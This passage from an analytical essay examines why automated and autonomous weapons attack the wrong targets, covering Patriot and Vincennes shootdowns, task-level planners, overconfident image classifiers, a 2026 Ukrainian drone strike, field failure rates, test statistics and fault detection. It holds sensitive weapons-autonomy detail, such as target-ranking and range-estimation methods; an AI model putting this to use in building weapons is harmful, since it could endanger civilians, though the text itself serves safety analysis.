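Ding looks for the main cause years earlier, in how the military buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when fundamental changes are expensive. Soldiers can end up with confusing displays, hazards that designers missed because they did not know how soldiers would use the system, and hazards that testers found too late. If Ding is right, most accidents should come from problems that people knew about or could easily have discovered.

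Dhahran seems to fit. The Army understood the error and had written a correction, but officials dismissed the danger because they misjudged how long soldiers would run their batteries. Ding goes too far, though, in claiming that better Army organisation could not have prevented the failure. A warning that told crews to restart every few hours might well have prevented it. A lack of revision does not fully explain the failure either, since fast revision can introduce faults as well as remove them. GAO counted six software modifications during the conflict, and according to Skeel, a modification stopped the errors from cancelling.

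The Tornado is stronger evidence for Ding. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to operator training. The Defense Science Board had also seen Mode 4 perform poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that this never led to a robust fix. A Mode 4 reply alone would have prevented the attack, and narrower criteria probably would have as well, so nobody needed to predict every condition behind the accident. A defender of Perrow could answer that it still required a dead transponder, missing codes, a landing approach that resembled an attack and a battery without its communications equipment, all in the same minute, and that nobody could have predicted that combination.

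Ding concedes that the Hornet fits Perrow's theory best. The ghost track came from an unexpected interaction between radars, and the new standby rule then interacted with automatic mode in a way that the tactical director either did not know about or forgot. Even so, Hawley had warned of the general danger in an unpublished 1992 paper on the risks of automating air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. That is compatible with Perrow's theory, because he claims that accidents of some kind will happen, not that anyone can say which. But such a general claim is difficult to test, because almost any accident in a complex weapon will seem to confirm it.

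Both explanations may also apply to the cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Aegis did not display the rate of climb, so operators had to work it out by comparing altitudes from different moments. A systems engineer with combat experience told Ding that he had argued with his boss for such a display. Aegis may also have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who checked the old number would then have received the altitude of the descending Navy aircraft. Some accounts describe this as a freak occurrence, but Ding replies that the software should at least have alerted the crew to the change.

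Ding has less evidence that a different process would make weapons safer. His one successful example is the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which programmers repaired within 12 hours with help from its users. It was not a weapon, and he acknowledges that it had been shown to work on only one mission. If programmers had talked to soldiers earlier, the result would probably have been narrower criteria for identifying missiles and a clearer limit on how long the system could run. But this could not have given the soldiers who shot down the Tornado much more than a minute to decide, because the time available depends largely on the speed of the threat.

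Hawley would reserve automatic mode for attacks with too many missiles for operators to handle, and the Army has since moved partly in that direction. By about 2020, according to Brookings, the Army's manual allowed Patriot to engage aircraft only in manual mode, with a person deciding whether to fire. Crews could still choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did. The aircraft rule protects a plane only if the software recognises it as one. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and fired at the Hornet as if it were a ballistic missile, so the rule would not have covered either plane.

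## Task-level programming and weapons that choose their own means

Patriot's programmers decided in advance how the system should treat each kind of track. A task-level planner instead searches possible sequences of actions for one that produces the result the user asked for. A soldier might order the depot robot to keep unauthorised vehicles out with the least force that will work. The planner would then choose between a siren, a steel barrier and the machine gun.

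Lozano-Pérez described task-level orders as completely independent of the robot, with no positions or paths that depend on how it is built. The same order therefore suits many different machines. The order is also the same whether or not the robot is damaged, so any information about the damage has to be in the robot's own stored descriptions.

### From an order to a plan

A planner solves a problem of roughly this form:

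find the plan π with the lowest *C*(π) for which *F*(*s*, π) is in *G*

*G* is the set of outcomes that satisfy the order, and *C* is the cost of a plan, which might include time, ammunition and expected harm. The world model supplies *s*, the current state of the surroundings. *F* predicts what will happen if the robot follows the plan, so it relies on the self-model for facts such as how fast the robot can drive. The robot then carries out the plan, monitors the results and makes a new plan if they differ from the prediction. A planner that works correctly can still cause harm if *G*, *C*, *s* or *F* is wrong.

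*G* and *C* can be wrong from the start, because people write them. Suppose the programmers count time and ammunition as costs but forget what is behind the target. The planner will then choose the quicker shot, even if that burst passes through a lorry into a house and a slower one would end in a sandbank. Programmers can make the same mistake in a robot-level program, but there an engineer can at least find the line that fires the gun and ask what might be behind the target. A planner can also combine actions in ways that nobody considered, such as parking the robot across the road, where it blocks ambulances as well as raiders.

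The robot's world model can become outdated before the robot uses it. In Lozano-Pérez's pump assembly, one arm places the cover on the base, and the program records the cover's position. The other arm later brings a pin to the first hole, whose position the program computes from that record. If somebody bumps the table between these steps, the record is wrong and the pin comes down in the wrong place. The arm can recover by moving the pin in a spiral until it drops into the hole, but a gun can't search for its target this way because each attempt would fire a shot.

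### A lorry at the gate

An invented example shows how a silent fault can produce a plan that is valid on the robot's model and wrong in the world. The depot robot stands at the gate and uses its camera to measure range. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an engineering post from a Swedish software company, describes a drone that does this without a depth sensor. The method treats the camera as a pinhole, which gives

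range = *f* × *H* / *h*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *H* is the object's real height and *h* is its height in the image in pixels. The depot robot's software uses *f* = 1,000 and has a stored height of 3 metres for lorries.

A jolt has pushed the zoom lens to double magnification, but the lens's position sensor still signals normal magnification. The image stays sharp. A lorry is 120 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second. It should be 25 pixels tall but is 50 pixels tall, so the software calculates a range of 1,000 × 3 / 50 = 60 metres. A separate radar measures the speed correctly. The world model therefore has the lorry reaching the gate in 6 seconds instead of the actual 12.

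The planner has three ways to stop it:

| Means | Time needed | If the lorry is 6 seconds away | If it is 12 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren and lights, so that the driver brakes | 10 seconds | Too slow | Works |
| Steel barrier | 8 seconds | Too slow | Works |
| Machine gun, fired at the cab | 2 seconds | Works | Works |

The planner chooses the gun because nothing else can satisfy the order in time. An engineer who checked the plan against the world model would find no mistake, since the gun is the least force that would stop a lorry 6 seconds away. But the driver was delivering bread and would have braked for the siren.

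Monitoring does not reveal the error either. The robot was ordered to keep the lorry out, and the lorry has stopped, so the log records a success. The robot had the evidence to detect the fault before it fired. Over one second, the range measured by the camera fell by only 5 metres while the radar measured a speed of 10 metres per second, but nobody had programmed the robot to compare the two.

### Lost abilities and worse substitutes

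A false self-model can lead to the same shot. Suppose the camera works and the planner correctly chooses the siren, but the cable to the siren has snapped. The self-model still lists the siren, so the robot sends the signal and waits for the lorry to slow down. The driver hears nothing and keeps going. After 5 seconds the planner runs again, and the world model now shows that the driver ignored a warning. Only 7 seconds remain and the barrier needs 8, so the planner chooses the gun. Patriot's software made a similar mistake when it treated the Tornado's missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

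An accurate self-model would prevent this mistake but could cause another. If the robot detects the snapped cable immediately, it removes the siren from its list and chooses the barrier. If the barrier's motor has also seized, it removes the barrier and chooses the gun. Each choice follows correctly from the order. The planner starts with the plan it ranks best, so removing options can only leave it with a plan it ranks equal or worse. If it is allowed to sacrifice a life to keep the lorry out, enough broken parts will eventually lead it to do so.

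Programmers can prevent this by setting a fixed limit on harm instead of weighing harm against other factors. For example, they could forbid the robot to fire at a vehicle that has not had a working warning. The planner may then find no plan, so it needs a fallback such as calling an operator. The limit could also lead to harm if the lorry is full of explosives, because the robot would have to hold fire until the lorry had been warned.

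Replanning is still useful. The learned policies described earlier kept sending commands suited to a healthy arm after a joint had locked. A planner with a correct self-model would look for another way to reach the plate, or find that there is none. This flexibility is dangerous in a weapon only because some of the alternatives use more force.

### How image recognition fills the world model

The lorry example assumed that the robot had recognised a lorry. In practice, much of a weapon's world model comes from learned image recognition, and Scaleout's drone shows how this can work. Its software runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and uses YOLOv8 Nano, a compact neural network that finds objects in images. The drone was set up to find three kinds of military vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles.

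For each object in an image, the network outputs a class, a box around the object, a confidence score and the time. The software then estimates the range with the pinhole formula and uses the drone's position and orientation to place the object on a map. The software takes the object's real size from its class, so a wrong label also gives a wrong position. If the network labels a 2-metre-tall van as a 4-metre-tall launcher, the software will place the van twice as far away as it is.

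Single estimates had errors of 0.5% to 5% in Scaleout's field tests. The software averages successive estimates, giving more weight to those with higher confidence, and this reduced the error to 1 or 2 metres. Averaging works well for errors that vary from one image to the next, such as those caused by jitter in the box, but it doesn't help when a twisted camera shifts every estimate to the same side. The average would then be wrong, and the close agreement between estimates would make it look reliable.

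A weighted formula ranks the detected objects, and the software sends the drone towards the highest-scoring one. One of them always ranks first, even if every detection is false, so the drone also needs a minimum score below which it attacks nothing.

If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the target's last known position and keeps searching. The software stores the time and confidence of the last sighting to help it judge whether to continue. This is sensible when smoke or a brief loss of detection interrupts tracking, but a lorry driving at 10 metres per second will be 300 metres away after half a minute. The drone resumes its pursuit when it detects the target again above a confidence threshold. A similar vehicle that has meanwhile parked near the old position may also score highly because it looks like the target, so a high score does not establish that the drone has found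 the same vehicle.

Drones in Scaleout's system also share their detections whenever they have a radio link. One drone with a damaged camera could therefore add a false target to the world models of several healthy drones. As with Patriot's ghost track, their agreement would not be independent evidence of a real target.

Scaleout acknowledges that a fixed recognition model reflects the conditions in its training data, and that snow, camouflage or new kinds of target will make it worse over time. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert would work badly in a city. The company's answer is to retrain models on images from the field and send out updates, perhaps several in a day. This should help when the whole fleet meets a new kind of camouflage, but it is less likely to help one drone with a scratched lens, because the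 updated model would be trained mostly on images from drones with undamaged lenses.

### Why confidence can stay high

A threshold on the confidence score protects people only if the score falls when the image gets worse. Many classifiers calculate confidence with a function called softmax. The network gives each class *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts these into numbers that add up to 1:

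confidence in class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*

Suppose the depot robot's classifier has to decide whether a person is carrying a rifle, a shovel or nothing, and the raw scores are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to a confidence in "rifle" of 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.94. Suppose a smeared image then produces raw scores of −2, −5 and −6. All three have fallen by 6, which could be a sign that the image resembles nothing in the training data. But the confidence is still 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

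YOLO networks usually score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. This lets the software reject an unfamiliar image but does not guarantee that it will, because training only on pictures from undamaged cameras does not constrain the scores for pictures from a damaged one.

Training can also make a network overconfident. A common method penalises the network by −ln *p*, where *p* is its confidence in the correct label. The penalty falls from 0.105 when *p* is 0.9 to 0.010 when *p* is 0.99, so training keeps raising the network's confidence even for pictures it already labels correctly.

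A network's score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. In a hypothetical example, 900 of every 1,000 people who score 0.9 for "rifle" in clear test pictures are carrying one, but only 600 of every 1,000 with that score are when the lens is scratched. Because calibration depends on the images as well as the network, a laboratory test can't certify the score for a camera that has since been damaged.

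Some damage, such as thick mud on the lens, would probably lower every confidence score, and the robot would then miss the raider. Damage that creates false evidence is more dangerous to bystanders. For example, a row of dead pixels in the camera chip puts a thin dark line across every image, which may look like a rifle barrel where it crosses a man's chest.

Systems with undamaged cameras make strange errors too. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a sales presentation from October 2020. An executive of a military sensor company claimed that its algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, but in the accompanying video a person in a car park and a tree were marked as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if they have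 seen it in tests. But if an infrared system first mistook a cluster of radiators for people during a battle, they would have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting was over.

Fei and colleagues found that robot arms succeeded less often when given blurred images, but this result does not show whether the systems' confidence also fell. That matters for a weapon that fires only when its confidence passes a threshold. Scaleout reports that heavy fog "challenged" its detection models but gives no figures for missed vehicles, false detections or confidence.

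### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Hindustan Times' summary of the investigation, reports that the drone was one of about six small fixed-wing aircraft that operators had launched towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had no radio link to the operators.

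The people who sent the drones had set the destination and loaded images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on its programmed course, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains. They had not designated a particular object to hit. As the drone came in, its software chose one, most likely the station's propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

The drone missed the petrol station and struck a wall of the apartment block, close to where people had taken shelter. The blast fatally injured three of them: Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

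This drone seems to have combined several of the methods described so far, following a course that people had fixed beforehand and then using a trained recogniser to pick the target. There is no public evidence that it had a planner to compare means of attack. Its instruction was task-level in a narrow sense, because people specified a place and a category of object and the software chose the object. More usually, on both sides of the war, an operator picks the target and the software only steers the drone through the last seconds, so a person has seen the particular object before the attack.

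Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded from the wreckage that the drone had flown without a pilot. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of them was transmitting. This makes remote control unlikely but does not show that the software chose a target. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The contents of the onboard computer are better evidence. Officials said that the Nvidia module was not encrypted, so specialists could read code that specified which objects the drone would recognise and attack.

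That evidence comes from officials and specialists of a country at war with Russia. Times reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones, which had not exploded, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

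Investigators have not publicly established why the drone missed. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station, but does not explain why. The building might have been absent from the drone's world model. The recogniser might have picked out something on the wall, or it might have correctly identified the tanks but the drone turned too slowly to reach them. Wind or a damaged control surface could also have caused the miss. A specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the Times that the system had learned to track objects in virtual reality. A system trained that way might perform badly on real images, but he did not give this as the cause.

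A more accurate drone might also have killed civilians, since people work and buy fuel at a petrol station and could have died in an explosion among propane tanks. If the drone's instructions did not require it to look for bystanders, they were already missing a constraint before anything went wrong in flight. It is therefore impossible to tell from the deaths alone whether the drone malfunctioned, because its software might have chosen exactly the kind of object its makers intended.

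### The Swedish demonstration

Six months earlier, a drone had chosen its own target and attacked it on a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors was demonstrating ALMA, a programme to develop a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that can search an area before it attacks. Scaleout supplied the onboard software. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

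People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by, continuously connected to the drone, but did not need to intervene. The drone searched for about 200 seconds and completed the mission in under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The pilot therefore had at most about two minutes between the end of the search and the end of the mission, more than the one minute the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado.

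A pilot with a good view of the target might well notice that the drone had picked a civilian lorry. A fault such as a twisted camera would be harder to catch. If it gave the drone a position 3 metres to one side, the pilot might see a sharp image of the right vehicle until the explosive missed it. The pilot also needs a working link, and the software's main military attraction is that it works without one. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises full autonomy with no reliance on continuous radio links. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antenna that a pilot could have used to intervene.

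Public information about the demonstration is also limited. TechRadar found that BAE's announcement does not mention the strike. The accuracy figures in Scaleout's engineering post may come from a different flight, because Tom's Hardware treats the two flights as separate and none of the three target types listed in the post is an engineering vehicle. One successful attack on a test range would in any case be weak evidence of how the software performs with a damaged sensor.

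Scaleout has deliberately tested how its system handles a lost connection. In a later surveillance demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, which Tom's Hardware also describes, the company weakened and then cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory. The computer kept analysing images at full speed, stored its detections and sent them when the connection returned. If the fault had been a scratched lens instead, the computer could have kept working just as steadily while filling its records with false detections.

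## How often robots fail in the field and what testing can show

One planned fault in a laboratory can't show how often a robot will break down in use. The usual measure is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the total hours of operation divided by the number of failures. If the depot robot patrols for 240 hours and breaks down ten times, its MTBF is 24 hours. A related measure, availability, is the share of time in which the robot is fit to work:

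availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean downtime)

If each breakdown puts the robot out of action for 20 hours, its availability is 24 / (24 + 20), or about 55%.

Suppose a failure is equally likely in every hour of operation. The chance that the robot completes a mission of *t* hours without failing is then

*R*(*t*) = exp(−*t* / MTBF)

If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 24 hours has a probability of exp(−8/24), or 72%, of completing an eight-hour patrol without breaking down. It would therefore break down on more than one patrol in four. Its chance of running for a full 24 hours without a failure is only exp(−1), or 37%.

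The constant failure rate is a simplification that ignores the robot's wear and the condition of the road. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* extends the method so that the failure rate can vary with operating conditions. If the depot robot fails once in 40 hours on gravel and once in 8 hours in mud, its chance of getting through four hours of each is exp(−4/40 − 4/8), or 55%. Some software faults don't fit a constant rate at all. Patriot's clock error, for example, was harmless for the first few hours but made the system lose its target after about 20 hours.

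### The early studies of ground robots

Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, pooled ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles, covering 15 models. One study followed the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests run from Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The mean time between failures (MTBF) was between 6 and 20 hours. By the formula above, a robot in that range would have a 26% to 67% chance of completing an eight-hour patrol. In one of the studies, 35 failures occurred in 32 days.

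Carlson and Murphy classified physical failures by the part that failed, such as a sensor, the power supply or the control system, and human failures by whether they arose in design or in use. They also recorded whether a crew could repair the robot in the field and whether the failure ended the mission. The main source of failure differed between studies. Effectors, the parts that act on the surroundings, caused half the failures in one study, while the control system caused 54% in another.

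In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) found a mean time between failures of 8 hours and an availability below 50% for 13 robots over two years. In *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) used three years of data from 15 robots and found that both figures had improved, to 24 hours and 54%. The later figures imply that an average failure put a robot out of action for about 20 hours. But the times varied so widely that Carlson and colleagues warned against using the averages to predict future failures.

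These robots are more than twenty years old, and people steered many of them by radio and video, so the figures mostly describe failures of tracks, motors and radio links. The figures are also skewed towards failures that are easy to notice. In one study cited in Carlson (2004), *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired it. A robot with a twisted camera might continue its patrol without anyone logging a failure.

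### Newer figures from sea, land and air

The largest recent dataset comes from Sentry, a civilian underwater research vehicle. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 of its dives, covering about 5,400 hours of operation. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives, or one for every 28 hours of operation, but only 24 ended early as failures, or one for every 225 hours. The count of 192 includes dives affected by bad weather and planning mistakes. It also depends on how language models classified the written dive reports, though the researchers decided the cases where two models disagreed.

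Failures of attack drones are better counted per sortie than per hour, because most of these drones fly only once. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* gives figures that Jajcay (2025) kept during six months with a Ukrainian team whose pilots steered small drones by video. About a quarter of the drones had a technical fault that prevented take-off. Of the sorties flown, 43% hit the intended target and exploded, and another 10% or so hit it without exploding, so nearly one in five of the drones that reached their target was a dud. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. An autonomous drone would avoid much of the jamming loss because it doesn't need a pilot's signal, but it would use the same batteries and warheads, which could still fail.

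Another team might have very different results. Volunteers built many Ukrainian drones in home workshops, and the Polish research institute OSW (2025) says their quality varies widely.

Ground robots in Ukraine must by now have run for far longer than Sentry. Units used them for more than 100,000 supply and evacuation missions between January and August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). A soldier quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that his unit's robot had made 18 sorties in a month and moved for 88.5 hours. Over that time, a robot with an MTBF of 24 hours would break down between three and four times on average, and would have only a 2.5% chance of not breaking down at all. A count of this robot's breakdowns would therefore be informative, although soldiers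 are more likely to talk about a robot that lasted a month than one that stopped working on its first day. Even complete records would contain little about weapons. Combat makes up 2% of ground-robot tasks in one Ukrainian brigade that uses the robots heavily, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

Researchers testing legged robots often count the times a person has to intervene. In *Autonomous Forest Inventory with Legged Robots* (2024), most interventions took about 15 seconds, typically to steer a four-legged robot out of a dead end. This is a minor problem with an operator present, but a robot without one might stay in the dead end until its battery ran out. One robot also got stuck on damp ground that its sensors had not detected. After five campaigns, *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) describes such hardware as mature enough for branches,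 mud and undergrowth.

A NASA humanoid that engineers tested for bomb disposal had trouble walking on two legs. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) attributes 6 of the robot's 14 failures to incorrect force and torque readings, which made it fall over. These were silent faults, which the controller did not detect, but the falls made them obvious to the engineers.

| Source | Machines | What was counted | Result |
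|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, 2003 | 13 ground robots | Failures | One per 8 hours |
| Carlson and colleagues | 15 ground robots | Failures | One per 24 hours |
| Thierauf and Scheutz | One underwater robot | Dives that departed from the plan | One per 28 hours |
| Thierauf and Scheutz | One underwater robot | Aborted dives | One per 225 hours |
| Jajcay | One team's attack drones | Sorties without a hit and explosion | 57% of sorties |

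Only the first two rows are reasonably comparable, because the same researchers used similar methods on similar robots. The closeness of 24 and 28 hours is a coincidence. The word "hours" can also be ambiguous. When *Results of the Survey* (2017) asked robot developers for their systems' MTBF, one group of answers ranged from minutes to a few hours and another from days to weeks, possibly because some people had included idle time. According to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019), makers of industrial robots claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours, but those robots work in places arranged to suit them.

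None of these figures measures the rate of unintended engagements. Most of the failures would have left a weapon stuck, grounded or off course, and a weapon that breaks down less often would not necessarily shoot the wrong person less often.

### What a clean test proves

Unintended engagements ought to be much rarer than breakdowns, so measuring them takes many more trials. Suppose testers put unarmed people in front of the depot robot *n* times, with its gun unloaded, and it never tries to fire. If its true chance of firing is *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

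(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. This means that any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean test, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if the robot fires once.

A short test can therefore make a dangerous weapon look safe. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties in 2003. At that rate, a test with 1,000 friendly sorties would have had a 95% chance of ending with no friendly aircraft shot down.

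A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict either. If 50 unarmed people pass the depot each day, the robot has more than 18,000 chances a year to make a mistake. At 1 in 10,000, it would fire at nearly two unarmed people a year, and a hundred such robots would fire at about 180.

### Why the bound may not hold in war

The 3/*n* rule covers only the conditions in the test. A robot that never fires wrongly with a clean lens, but does so once in 100 encounters with a muddy one, could pass 30,000 trials on a dry range. The rule would then give an apparent upper limit of 3/30,000, or 1 wrong firing in 10,000 encounters. If the lens is muddy in 5% of encounters in the field, the overall rate will be 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times that limit.

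Testers could add mud to their trials, but an enemy will look for conditions they left out. Hall (2017), then an analyst for the American Joint Staff, warns in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts. If raiders discover that the robot ignores anyone carrying a door, they will all carry one, and the robot's rate of missed attackers could rise from almost zero to almost 100% without any part breaking.

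Repeating a trial may also add less evidence than running a new one. If testers film 30 scenes and show each one to the robot 1,000 times, they get 30,000 results. The repetition can catch an intermittent fault, such as a loose cable. But if the recogniser always gives the same answer to the same picture, it has taken only 30 separate tests, so the upper bound on its chance of misreading a new scene is about 10%. Even that bound assumes that the scenes are a random sample of what the robot will meet.

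A software update raises a similar problem because the old trials tested the old program. Engineers can still use earlier results after correcting a spelling mistake on a display, but they can't assume that a retrained recogniser has the same error rate as the old one. If a company sends out several updates a day, as Scaleout envisages, its engineers can't run 30,000 physical trials on each. They can rerun old images in a simulator within hours, but they will only find faults that the simulator reproduces.

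### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Robots that run the same software share its faults, whereas hardware faults often affect one robot at a time. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists faulty or outdated training data among the risks of military AI. If such data train a recogniser to classify surveyors' tripods as rifles, every robot that uses it will be dangerous to surveyors.

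An average failure rate does not show whether robots fail independently or all at once from a shared fault. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, one robot will fail about every ten days, and the army can investigate before many more do. If they all come from one shared fault, all 1,000 robots will fail on the same day, after an average of about 27 years without a failure. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, but years of safe service would be poor evidence that the robots have no shared fault.

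Shared faults also undermine redundancy, the practice of adding a second part in case the first is wrong. Suppose the depot robot fires only if two recognisers both label a person as armed, and each wrongly does so for 1 unarmed person in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same person with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But suppose one error in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a tripod that looks like a rifle in the training pictures they share. Their shared error rate is 0.001, and each has a separate error rate of 0.009. The chance that both are wrong is now about

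0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or 1 in 925

That is almost eleven times as high. A third recogniser would bring the rate down to 1 in a million if the errors were independent, but one with the same weakness would barely help, leaving the rate at about 1 in 1,000.

Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons would be better. A radar doesn't depend on the camera's training pictures or a clean lens. But if the radar and camera are bolted to the same mast, a lorry that backs into it can still twist both by the same two degrees.

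### The first-generation problem

If testing can't find every fault, some will appear only in use. Lin and colleagues call this the first-generation problem. Makers normally correct a product's early errors in the next version, which is tolerable for a web browser because the errors do little harm to its first users. An error in an armed robot may kill someone before the makers learn of it. Lin and colleagues recommend rigorous testing, but they doubt that it can prove any robot free of errors, because a battlefield differs from a test range and the software may have millions of lines of code.

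One option is to use combat robots first in areas of heavy fighting, where commanders can presume that civilians have fled. This would expose jammed turrets and bad navigation at a lower risk to civilians. But it would give very little evidence about how the robots treat civilians. If a robot met ten civilians in such an area and spared them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would still be about 26%. An army that then moved the robot to a town would again face much of the uncertainty of a first deployment.

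Lin and colleagues also argue against requiring robots to be perfect. Following Arkin, they argue that a robot should behave better than soldiers, but that one that behaves no worse may be good enough while the technology improves. They imagine a girl chasing a ball towards a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her, but a robot feels no fear that could make it overreact.

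This is a good reply to anyone who demands an error-free weapon, since soldiers make mistakes too. If a robot would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, rejecting it for being imperfect would lead to more civilian deaths. But the example removes only one cause of error, which is fear. The soldier might recognise a child's game at a glance, while a robot with a scratched lens might label the ball as a grenade. Which of them would shoot fewer children depends on their error rates from all causes.

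To compare robots with soldiers, researchers would need to know how many people each had encountered who were not lawful targets, and how many of those each had attacked. For soldiers, the first number is harder to get than the second, because a soldier who correctly holds fire seldom reports it. Robots could log every encounter, but a robot that mistakes a shovel for a rifle will log a lawful attack. In both cases, independent investigators would have to establish who the dead were. Researchers would also need to count the attackers that each missed, because a robot that never fired would harm no civilians but would also stop no attackers.

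The encounters also have to be similar. Robots guarding an empty road will look safer than soldiers searching houses, whatever their abilities. If the army could give a soldier the robot's cameras and a remote-controlled gun, that soldier would be a fairer comparison than one on foot with a rifle, and would also feel less fear.

Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 1 in 500 of the unarmed people they meet, and robots 1 in 1,000. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 23,500 encounters with soldiers and as many with robots to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if the robots had a lower error rate, they might still share a fault that nothing had yet triggered.

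A comparison between robots and soldiers must also reflect the robots' condition in the field. Suppose robots wrongly attack in 1 in 1,000 encounters when undamaged and 1 in 50 when they have an undetected fault, and that one encounter in ten involves a faulty robot. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, or about 1 in 345. This is higher than the soldiers' rate of 1 in 500, even though undamaged robots make half as many mistakes as soldiers.

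## Detecting damage and continuing to operate with it

In that comparison, robots with undetected faults made more than two-thirds of the wrongful attacks, although they took part in only one encounter in ten. If the software could detect a fault, it could hold fire, call an operator or compensate for the damage. Detection usually starts with a *residual*, which is the difference between a predicted reading and the measured one:

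residual = predicted reading − measured reading

The software raises an alarm when the size of the residual, the difference between a measured value and its prediction, exceeds a threshold. The prediction can come from a map, another sensor or a model of how the robot moves. In the earlier example of the lorry at the gate, the camera's first range and the radar's speed gave a predicted range of 50 metres after one second, but the camera then measured 55. With a threshold of 3 metres, this 5-metre residual would have exposed the faulty zoom lens before the gun fired.

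### Choosing a threshold

Readings vary a little even when nothing is broken. Suppose the depot robot is parked at the gate and checks its camera once a second against a gatepost, whose bearing it can calculate from its map. With a healthy camera, the residuals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5°. If a stone twists the camera by 2°, the centre of the curve moves to 2°.

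| Alarm threshold | False alarms in an eight-hour watch | Chance that one check misses the twist |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | About 1,310 | 2% |
| 1.5° | About 78 | 16% |
| 2° | About 2 | 50% |
| 2.5° | One in about 60 watches | 84% |

Missing the twist in one check matters less if the robot has time for another. With a threshold of 2°, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Averaging works better, provided the noise in each check is independent. The average of 16 residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.125°, so a threshold of 1° would almost never give a false alarm or miss the twist. But 16 checks take 16 seconds, in which a lorry at 10 metres per second covers 160 metres. The averaged check would also almost always miss a smaller twist of 0.5°.

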